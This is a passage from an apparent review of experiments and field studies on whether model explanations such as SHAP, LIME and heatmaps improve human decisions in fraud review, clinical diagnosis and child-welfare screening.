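Here $D^b$ stands for the human judgments, $\hat{y}_S$ is the expected prediction given only the inputs in $S$, and $r$ is the ideal reasoner's average payoff on cases with this prediction. Ordinary SHAP scores for a house price are in dollars, while ILIV-SHAP scores are in units of payoff. An input can therefore change the predicted price a lot and still get a low ILIV-SHAP score if it adds almost no information beyond what people had already taken into account.

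Guo and colleagues tested the method on 421 people, again with houses in Ames. Each person estimated 12 prices alone, then revised the estimates after seeing a model's predictions. Everyone saw six features, including the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials. The researchers labelled these two "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales, so people could see the numbers but had little idea what they meant.

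One half of the design compared two models. The first used all six features, with some noise added to make it less accurate. The second used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were almost equal, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the price, but the first used more information that the participants did not have.

The experiment also varied the display. Some people saw only the prediction, some also saw a table of SHAP scores, and some saw the SHAP table with its rows ranked and highlighted by ILIV-SHAP. The results below show how far people's average percentage error fell, in percentage points, between their first and second estimates.

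| Model | Prediction alone | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Uses the four familiar features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Ordinary SHAP scores made practically no difference with either model. With the first model, the highlights increased the improvement by about one point, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Greater compliance does not seem to explain this, because people who saw the highlights moved no closer to the model's predictions than people who saw no explanation. People who saw SHAP alone did tend to move closer.

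With the second model, the highlights reduced the improvement by about as much as they had increased it with the first. The experiment did not include random highlights as a placebo, but a placebo effect is less likely because it should have helped with both models. The second model's highlights could mark only features that people already understood, and they may have led people to give those features too much weight. Similarly, if a hospital's model adds little to what its doctors already know, such highlights could make the doctors' decisions worse.

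The reversal also matters for the paper's broader claim that people improve more when the model has more information that they lack. Averaged over the three displays, the first model helped slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance. Without the highlights, the second model helped slightly more. The extra information seems to have been useful only when the display highlighted it.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they built the advantage into the experiment by disguising two features so that people would need the model's help with them. A doctor, by contrast, knows what lactate means. The model also had evidence that the person lacked, which is the reverse of the case with the family's remark. The experiment shows that an explanation can help people use the model's evidence, but it did not test whether they can add their own. To use the method, the hospital would also have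 to record its doctors' own estimates before they saw the score, for enough patients with known outcomes.

People often leave much of a model's information unused even when it isn't disguised. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 dataset in which 1,088 people gave their confidence in an answer to a yes-or-no question before and after seeing a classifier's confidence, with no explanation. Across four tasks, the advice reduced people's squared error by between about an eighth and just over a third of the reduction possible from combining it with their own judgments.

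### Radiologists who treat overlapping evidence as independent

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why professionals fail to gain from such advice. They recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the image alone, with the image and an AI system's disease probabilities, with the image and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, the vital signs and the laboratory results. The AI system used only the image, so the history was evidence that only the radiologist could use.

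There was no definitive test for most of the diseases, so the researchers measured how close each radiologist came to the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. On this measure, the AI system did better than 78% of the participants. Showing the radiologists its probabilities did not improve their assessments on average, but showing them the clinical history did. Their estimates did move towards the AI system's probabilities. This improved their assessments when the AI system was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Assistance also helped the radiologists when they were unsure themselves and harmed them when they were confident.

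To find out how radiologists combined the evidence, the researchers compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI system. In one version of the experiment, at least two weeks passed before a radiologist saw the same patient again. In the model that best described the results, radiologists gave the AI system's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

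The two errors have different consequences. Suppose a radiologist looks at an image and puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%. If the AI system's prediction is independent of her reading and should triple the odds, the right answer is 75%. If she counts only half of the prediction's weight of evidence, she reaches 63%, which is too low but better than 50%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting on its own never makes assistance harmful.

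Suppose the AI system responded to the same shadow that she did. Its prediction then adds nothing, and the right answer is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent moves to 75%, or to 63% if she also underweights it. Both estimates are worse than the one she would have made without the prediction. This is double counting, as with the score and the bar, but here the model's evidence overlaps with the person's own reading. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models this error, and in its model the benefit of assistance depends first on how much the AI system adds to what the person already knows.

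The researchers estimate that, because of these errors, a hospital would do best for most patients to leave the diagnosis to either the radiologist alone or the AI system alone. Many more patients would benefit from a radiologist with AI assistance if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

The radiologists saw probabilities without explanations, so the study can't show whether an explanation would have corrected either error. A faithful heatmap over the shadow might alert a radiologist that the AI system was relying on the same evidence she was. It might equally reassure her that she was right to worry about that spot, as people judging used cars were reassured when the separate verdicts agreed.

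People may respond too little to an AI system for different reasons in different tasks. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked lay people to judge whether statements were true or false with the help of an AI system's probability, again without explanations. Like the radiologists, the participants responded too little to the AI system. But they gave its prediction about the right weight and were overconfident in their own evidence, whereas the radiologists undervalued the prediction.

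A hospital would need to know which of these errors its doctors make before trying to correct it. Publishing the model's accuracy could help doctors who undervalue the score. It would help much less with a doctor who weighs the score correctly but is too sure of her own impression. She would need to find out how often her impressions are right.

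## Experiments with professionals on their own kind of case

Most participants in the decision experiments were lay people, who had little basis for judging whether an explanation made sense. A fraud analyst or a doctor might notice when a model relies on something irrelevant. But expertise could make explanations redundant, because professionals already know which inputs to check.

Some experiments with professionals can't show whether explanations add anything to a model's predictions, because no one in them saw the prediction without an explanation. Lundberg and colleagues (2018), for example, asked five anaesthetists to judge from records of past operations the risk of a patient's blood oxygen falling too low. The anaesthetists did better with a model explained by SHAP than on their own. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine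 Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) object that the model's predictions could account for the whole gain.

### Reviewing alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people decide which of a model's alerts are genuine, as many jobs require. They had fraud investigators and doctors in mind, but their participants were students who knew the basics of explainable machine learning, so their results are most useful as a baseline for the studies of professionals.

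In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates reviewed ten people whom a model had flagged as earning more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they answered once after seeing five features and the model's confidence, and again after seeing the SHAP scores. Their accuracy was 59% before seeing the scores and 61% after, and the test was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points or more.

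In the second experiment, 57 people, most of them graduate students, reviewed alerts about school pupils' maths results, using 13 features. SHAP again made no clear difference, but this result is much less certain. For an explanation that neither matched nor contradicted people's intuitions, the data are compatible with SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer or more than doubling them.

SHAP did affect what the students thought about. When a pupil's absences had a large SHAP score, 11 of 29 students mentioned the absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of 20 who saw no explanation.

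### Three fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test with three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer used a model that automatically approved payments with low risk scores and declined those with high ones. The analysts' job was to review the payments in between, where the model was unsure.

They reviewed 1,300 past payments, half of them fraudulent, and accepted or declined each one. In the first stage they saw only the payment details. In the next stage they also saw the model's score, and in the last stage an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six inputs with the largest attribution scores, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The attribution scores came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

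| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 60 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 45 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 46 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50 |

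The score made the analysts faster, but their accuracy fell to barely better than chance. Adding explanations seems to have restored most of the lost accuracy, although Jesus and colleagues report that this gain was not statistically significant. They had planned the experiment to detect differences of about 15 points, and the largest gain was 9. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain as significant, contrary to the original paper.

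### The same analysts, a different result

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, the same model and the same explanation methods. The payments came from the same set, but no analyst saw a payment they had already reviewed. The researchers changed the design to make it more like the analysts' real job.

- Fraud made up 15% of the payments, as it does among those the analysts normally review.
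- Analysts could escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague.
- Each display covered 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.
- Two displays served as placebos. One showed randomly chosen model inputs as if they were the important ones, and the other showed irrelevant facts, such as the last digit of the card number.
- The main measure was the revenue lost through mistakes, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

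To illustrate the last measure, suppose the analysts review 20 payments of $100 each, three of them fraudulent. The researchers value a legitimate customer's future purchases at three times the current one, so each legitimate payment is worth $400 and all 17 are worth $6,800. Missing one fraud costs $300, or 4.4% of that total. Blocking one legitimate payment costs $80, or 1.2%, because the customer may pay another way and will probably come back. The researchers estimated these values partly from what the analysts told them.

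| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 66 |
| Details, score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 |
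| Details, score and random inputs | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62 |

This time the score made the analysts more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their decisions on any measure. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made them significantly slower than they were with the score alone. Placebo explanations did about as well as real ones, so the choice of inputs to display seems to have made little difference.

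Fewer escalations alone would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that analysts saved per payment when they had the score. The researchers added ten minutes for each escalated payment, and analysts with the score escalated 2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%.

The analysts could tell the placebos from the real explanations. They were less confident with the placebos and rated the information much lower, but their decisions were no worse. Real explanations raised their confidence without improving their decisions. They were sure of their answer 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. In the first experiment, the analysts had liked LIME least, probably because its explanations looked so alike, with one input appearing in about 90% of them.

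There was no evidence that the explanations helped, and they may have done harm. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone but only 38% to 41% with a real explanation. Each display covered only about 75 fraudulent payments, so this drop could easily be chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out a real loss.

### Which changes reversed the conclusion

Switching the measure from accuracy to lost revenue changes how the displays rank. In the second experiment, LIME gave the highest accuracy but also the largest loss, because the analysts using it blocked few legitimate payments but missed a lot of fraud. Approving every payment would have been 85% accurate, better than any display in the table, but in the example with 20 payments it would have lost 13% of the revenue. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide when fraud is rare and expensive. The new measure can't fully explain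 why the two experiments' results differ, though, because the accuracy gain that explanations seemed to bring in the first experiment also disappeared in the second.

The change in the fraud rate does not explain the different results arithmetically either. Averaging the share of fraud the analysts caught and the share of legitimate payments they let through gives the accuracy they would have had if half the payments in each experiment were fraudulent. On this measure, analysts were 4 to 7 points more accurate with explanations than with the score alone in the first experiment, and 3 to 5 points less accurate in the second.

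Most of that change comes from the score-only display. Analysts using it caught 25% of the fraud in the first experiment and 49% in the second, and the share of legitimate payments they blocked fell from 20% to 12%. Performance with the real explanations changed much less. The real explanations looked helpful in the first experiment mainly because the analysts had done so badly with the score alone.

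The reason they did so badly is less clear. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate clashed with the analysts' expectations. Consistent with this, the analysts accepted about 77% of the payments in the score-only stage, although half were fraudulent. However, they had the same expectations when they saw no score, and did better. They also always saw the score before the explanations, so practice may have contributed to the apparent gain from the explanations. The second experiment changed too many things at once to show which mattered most.

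The first experiment also had no placebo, so random inputs might have produced the same apparent gain. Both experiments relied on the same three people, so neither can show how analysts in general would respond.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed because the model picks up the same signals as the analysts. In interviews, the analysts said the explanations helped them find parts of the payment record to focus on, but they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted inputs related to their own past decisions. The explanations in the experiment added to what the analysts had to read, and the analysts suggested using them to rearrange the screen instead, so that they would not have to scan the entire record.

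### Accepting advice and being right

A medical model often gives a definite recommendation, so researchers can separately measure how often clinicians accept the advice and how accurate they are when the advice is right and when it is wrong. Researchers could not do this in the fraud experiments because a score in the uncertain range does not clearly recommend either decision.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested a mock-up of a diagnostic algorithm only on cases where its advice was correct. Anything that made people follow the advice more often, including a placebo, would therefore have improved their accuracy. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance, but its results can't show whether the explanations would have made that worse.

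In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician judged five cases alone and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and one in three was wrong. One of the wrong ones was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

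Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated each possible choice as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst). The recommendations came with no explanation, a placebo, a feature-based explanation or prescribing rules. The placebo was only a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The feature-based explanation highlighted four aspects of the patient's medical history. The prescribing rules gave medical reasons, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

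The table shows the clinicians' average ratings. Without any recommendation they scored 0.357.

| Explanation | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations significantly improved decisions when the recommendation was right. When it was wrong, clinicians who saw the feature-based explanation did significantly worse than they had alone. This is the study's best-known result, but it does not show that the explanation caused the harm. Wrong advice also lowered the score when it came without an explanation, and the difference between the two scores, 0.298 and 0.262, is small enough to be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that showing the features did not prevent wrong advice from making clinicians' decisions worse.

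An overall average would have hidden this. With two right recommendations for every wrong one, clinicians scored 0.352 with the feature-based explanation, 0.362 with no explanation and 0.357 with no recommendation.

Clinicians seldom accepted the recommendations. Those who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, and those who were extremely familiar with it chose it 5% of the time. Following every recommendation would have earned a score of 0.667, nearly double what clinicians achieved alone. They ignored most of the good recommendations, yet still made worse choices when the recommendation was wrong. The screen also listed four other drugs that the experts considered reasonable, so clinicians who rejected a wrong recommendation could easily find a better one.

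Asking clinicians for their opinions would have been misleading. Those more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations more useful and were more confident in their choices, but they followed the advice less and chose worse drugs.

### Heatmaps that should have given the model away

Unlike the feature-based explanations in the antidepressant study, those tested in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) gave clinicians an obvious sign that a recommendation was wrong. This was close to the exception that Fok and Weld allow for explanations that expose a blatant fault.

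The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

Each clinician first judged two patients alone, then six with AI predictions. Three of those six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted areas of low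 bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the standard model, the heatmap group gained 1.5 points more than the other group, but the plausible ranges for the two gains overlap widely. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps regained about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could also be chance. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have remained well below their unaided accuracy.

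Much of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have, according to The Hospitalist. Jabbour told the same publication that the team had made the heatmaps obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice. She told Malcom and Smith that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A patch of colour over a bone marks the area the model relied on but does not show that the model is using the patient's age. To catch the fault, the clinician has to recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant, conclude that the model is unreliable and set its prediction aside. The results don't show at which step clinicians went wrong.

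The biased predictions also made clinicians less accurate than they had been alone. The clinicians gave these predictions too much weight, even though they had evidence the model did not have. According to Malcom and Smith, the model based its diagnosis on the X-ray, while the clinicians also had the patient's symptoms, examination and blood tests. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also had evidence of their own and combined it badly with the model's.

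A hospital can't judge whether its model would help on balance without knowing how often the model is biased. If the averages in the table held on its wards, predictions without heatmaps would do more harm than good once about a fifth of them came from a biased model. With heatmaps, the limit would be about a third. This apparent advantage of heatmaps depends on the two differences that could be due to chance.

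*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes another experiment in which a heatmap added little to an AI prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad heatmap was added to the prediction. The gain from the heatmap was not significant, and practice may explain it, since the neurosurgeons saw the heatmap last.

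The review rated fewer than one in six of its studies as having a low risk of bias, and several of these low-risk studies can't show whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. The most rigorous one compared three kinds of explanation, but its 118 participants were not medical experts. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who found heatmaps easy to understand and trustworthy. Like the interviews about SHAP charts, these ratings don't show whether anyone made a better diagnosis.

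None of these experiments gave lay people and professionals the same cases, so they cannot measure the effect of expertise directly. But the professionals made less use of the explanations than one might have hoped. The fraud analysts recognised poor explanations but did not decide differently, and heatmaps chosen to look wrong did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

### What case descriptions leave out

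The medical experiments with written cases leave out much of a clinician's work, including the examination of the patient. Someone else has already decided which findings to report. A doctor who doubts a prediction can't listen to the chest again, repeat the lactate test or ask the family what they meant. A good explanation might prompt such checks, so the experiments could underestimate its value. They also can't show whether it would discourage a doctor from checking.

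The clinicians also had fewer options than in practice. In the study by Jacobs and colleagues, they could not choose drug combinations or non-drug treatments, and they could not ask the patient which side effects she would tolerate.

Time pressure might lead a doctor to accept a prediction without reading the bars, or to dismiss the whole display and go to the next patient. In the fraud study, SHAP explanations added 16 seconds per case compared with the score alone. A similar delay may be trivial for one patient, but it could add up for a doctor who receives alerts all day.

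Mistakes in these experiments did not harm patients, and participants did not have to defend their decisions to a family or a colleague. Jacobs and colleagues gave each clinician a $20 gift card regardless of their answers. On a ward, a doctor might examine the evidence more carefully because a patient's life depends on it, or might follow the model because ignoring a warning that turned out to be right would be hard to justify.

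Short experiments also give clinicians little chance to learn how a model behaves. Jacobs and colleagues deliberately prevented this by telling participants that each recommendation came from a different model. A ward doctor who uses the same software for months may discover that it tends to score a certain kind of patient too high, or she may stop noticing its explanations. The fraud analysts seem to have got better at ignoring explanations as the experiment went on.

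The fraud studies come closer to ordinary work because the analysts reviewed real payments on a familiar kind of screen. In interviews after the second experiment, they said they had treated the payments as they would a client's. But the payments were old, with known outcomes, and the analysts could not contact customers.

Researchers also choose how often the model is wrong. A third of the recommendations in the antidepressant study were wrong, and half the predictions in the respiratory study came from a biased model. Hospitals would hope for a model that makes far fewer mistakes, and the average effect of its advice would look better. But rare mistakes may be harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen a hundred sound predictions has less reason to examine the next one.

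## Deployed systems and the rules for their operators

The most closely studied system in daily use is a risk score at the hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff have had the score since August 2016, and in the studies described here they saw it without any explanation. They also had plenty of information that the score didn't take into account, because they spoke to the callers.

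### One number for a whole family

A call screener questions the caller, looks up the county's records on the family and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides. Both see a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from hundreds of pieces of data about the people named in the report.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton et al., 2022) describes the version in use until late 2018. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Another predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the family. They could not tell whether a score of 15, for example, reflected the eldest child's risk of foster care or the youngest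 child's risk of another report. A foster care score of 18 or more brought up a message that the county must investigate, but a supervisor could override it by recording the reasons.

The web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, from Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS), describes the tool's score as the likelihood of harm within two years. An earlier page (Allegheny County DHS, 2019) says more precisely that the tool predicts placement in foster care. Officials and courts decide on placements, so the score partly predicts their decisions.

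Most American child welfare agencies use simpler tools. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), about two-thirds of states have some version of Structured Decision Making, a risk assessment that workers fill in by hand. Workers who enter the answers know what the result takes into account. Allegheny's tool collects its data automatically, which saves time but means the screener has to guess which information it used.

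### When the scores were wrong

For more than a year after the launch, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. Database queries returned zeros for certain inputs, so a parent with a record could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with the scores they did see. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

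After the launch, staff responded to the tool by investigating more of the families with high scores and fewer of those with low ones, while the share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they did not follow the tool blindly. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was lower than it should have been, and about 30% of the others.

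The results of the investigations suggest that these were good choices. Among investigated families in the same range of displayed scores, more than half of those with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. The investigating caseworkers did not see the tool's score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

Staff were less successful at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the families who had received the mandatory message by mistake, compared with 66% of all families who received it. Some investigations of the wrongly flagged families may have been justified for other reasons, since even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction.

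De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff coped partly because they could still open the original records, which were correct, and had learned to read them before the tool existed. The researchers suggest an explanation could have exposed the fault or discouraged staff from looking at the records.

Which of these happened might have depended on the display's design. Suppose the software wrongly recorded that a mother had no earlier referrals. A full chart might have shown "no earlier referrals" as a factor lowering the score, and a screener with the mother's file open would have seen the contradiction, but a chart of only the three longest bars might have left that factor out. The fault mostly removed evidence of risk, and missing evidence is hard to notice in a short list of top factors.

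### Guessing at the model's reasons

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. The county had told staff little about the model because its designers feared that people who knew how it worked would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

Screeners investigated the tool themselves. They bet on a family's score before running it. Some ran it with a relative left out, then again with the relative included, and compared the results. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct check over inferring an input's effect from attribution scores, although the screeners had to alter a family's report to do it.

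The table compares some of their beliefs with the model's actual weights.

| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier referrals raise the score | They did |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely true |
| More people on the report raise the score | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| More contact with public services raises the score | Substance abuse records raised it slightly and records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly. The model stopped using welfare records in 2018 |
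| The current allegation makes no difference (some staff) | The broad type of allegation has counted since 2018 |

Staff intuitions about the tool were often right, but staff could not tell which ones were wrong. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added two to an existing case and saw it rise. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change to the inputs. Experiences like these led some staff to consider the tool unreliable.

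These guesses affected decisions because staff used them to judge whether a score was too high. For example, separated parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly. Each report counts as an earlier referral and can raise the score, even if the child is in no danger. In another case, staff believed that a father's record had raised the score, but they knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child.

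This private evidence differs from the family's remark on the ward. The score did not include the remark, and an input list was enough to show the doctor that. A screener who knows about the custody dispute has a reason to discount evidence that the score does include. If the repeated reports account for most of a score of 19, she should perhaps ignore the score. If a parent's drug use accounts for most of it, the dispute changes little. The input list is the same in both cases, but attribution scores could help her tell them apart.

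Running the model again without the disputed reports would be better still, and one screener asked for this kind of tool. The result would not show whether the reports were malicious, though, and a screener who assumed they were could decide against a necessary investigation.

Staff also wanted explanations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. One said that seeing "the top three things influencing the score" would make the tool feel more like a colleague and less like an instruction. Others wanted help justifying their decisions to the caseworkers who had to investigate.

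Staff described two problems that no chart would have solved. Several believed that managers were watching how often they overrode the mandatory message, and some said they occasionally followed it against their own judgement. Many also thought the tool predicted the wrong thing. They were trying to establish whether a child was safe now, while the model predicted events over two years. When a caller had reported only that a teenager was missing school, even a perfectly faithful explanation of his high score would explain the two-year prediction, not whether he was safe now.

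### Why the outcomes do not settle it

Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than staff did. This does not show that the county would make better decisions by following the tool automatically, partly because staff had other aims and the county's decision affects the outcome.

If the tool recommends investigating a family and the supervisor decides against it, the child is less likely to enter foster care, since nobody from the county has visited, and more likely to be reported again. Nobody can observe what would have happened after an investigation. The ward has the same problem, because a patient who stays stable after a nurse acted on the alert, and because of it, looks the same in the data as one who was never in danger.

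Researchers have to choose substitutes for the missing outcomes. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By these measures, according to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate and may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate. The two measures are too different to simply add together.

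Studies of racial disparity avoid some of this difficulty because they can compare the decisions themselves. Cheng and colleagues calculated that following the tool automatically would have led to investigations for 71% of Black children and 51% of white children. When staff made the decisions, the gap was 9 percentage points instead of 20. The researchers later recalculated their figures. A summary with the same title from GroupLens (2022), a research group at the University of Minnesota, uses the new figures and still credits staff with reducing the disparity. In *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), two of whom helped develop the tool, compared decisions with and without it and found that introducing it had reduced disparities. A smaller gap may be fairer, but it does not show that staff identified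 the right children.

None of these comparisons can show what an explanation would add, because nobody in Allegheny had one. Agencies rarely assign explanations at random. Even a randomised test would need an outcome that the county learns about whether or not it investigates, such as hospital treatment for an injury.

The county's undated web page still describes the tool as in use. According to a report from the Pulitzer Center, neither families nor their lawyers are allowed to know the scores, so families cannot check the tool's role in their own cases. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes such systems, expects the tool to become an issue in a federal lawsuit against the county. WPXI's *Federal judge clears family's federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF* does not mention the tool, but reports that on 31 March 2026 a judge allowed a couple with disabilities to proceed with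 a claim that the county had wrongly ended their parental rights.

### What screeners wanted from attribution scores

Screeners in Larimer County, Colorado, tried the kind of display that Allegheny's staff had asked for. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 of them for a year while the county was introducing a similar score. The model was a regression with 461 inputs, many of which had little or no weight.

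Three teams of screeners first discussed past cases with only the score. When the score contradicted their own view, they tended to ignore it or invent a reason for it. One team said they didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it.

The researchers then built several displays, and 13 screeners used four of them on seven cases. The reports were real, with the names changed, but the family data were artificial. Across 73 case reviews, screeners described the displays as helpful this often:

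| Display | Found helpful |
|---|---|
| SHAP scores for this case | 91.8% |
| Typical inputs and outcomes for past cases with the same score | 20.5% |
| A sandbox for changing inputs and seeing the new score | 16.4% |
| Which inputs matter to the model in general | 0% |

The SHAP page had an advantage because it opened by default and screeners normally spend only five to ten minutes on a case. But screeners preferred the page so strongly that this probably does not fully explain their preference. The page also matched their usual practice of listing the factors that make a child more or less safe.

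That resemblance can also mislead screeners. At their suggestion, the researchers labelled inputs that raised the score "risk factors" and inputs that lowered it "protective factors". In social work, a protective factor is something that makes a child safer, such as a trusted adult, but here the term covered any input that lowered the score. One participant noticed a large protective bar for two parents' missing dates of birth, "which I can't imagine is protective". If the input had been more plausible, a screener could easily have mistaken a quirk of the county's records for a fact about the family.

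Other complaints led to useful changes. Screeners found hundreds of inputs overwhelming, so the final version showed ten by default. The model also included a child's age both as a number and as a set of age groups, so one could have a long bar while the other had none. The researchers combined these into a single bar for age. Any display whose inputs are different versions of the same fact could easily be improved in this way, without losing anything a screener could use.

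The reason screeners most often gave for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own view. The explanation therefore has the least influence when the screener and the model disagree, which is when it might be most useful. Zytek and colleagues also saw no sign that screeners used explanations to correct the model's errors. When screeners thought the model was wrong about a case, they usually disregarded it.

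The study did not measure whether the SHAP page improved decisions, and it had no comparison group with the score alone.

### Who looks at the explanations

In many organisations, the main users of explanations are machine-learning engineers rather than decision-makers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020) reports interviews with about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common way to calculate it. Most of the explanations in use went to engineers, who needed them to find faults in their models. This is a sensible use, because an engineer can test a suspicion by changing the model and running it again, which a doctor or a call screener cannot do.

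In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted how many people outside the engineering team looked at explanations. In July 2023, a hospital in Taiwan introduced software for planning nurses' shifts. Each nurse had an hour of training and could look up SHAP scores for her own assignments. Of the 156 nurses, 82 (53%) viewed the scores at least once in each scheduling cycle.

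Nurses who looked at the explanations more often were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.456, so differences in viewing could account for about a fifth of the variation in satisfaction. But satisfied nurses may have been more willing to explore the software, as Shia and colleagues acknowledge. The new rosters were also much fairer. New nurses made up 27% of the staff, and their share of night shifts fell from 42% to 27%, which gave them good reason to be happier whether or not they looked at the explanations.

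Of the nurses, 78% said that SHAP helped them understand their shifts, but nobody tested whether they understood the explanations. The SHAP scores explained a model that predicted how much work each nurse could take on. A separate program then produced the roster by balancing those predictions against staffing rules, skills and other nurses' requests, so a nurse could understand her SHAP chart fully and still not know why she had been given a Sunday shift.

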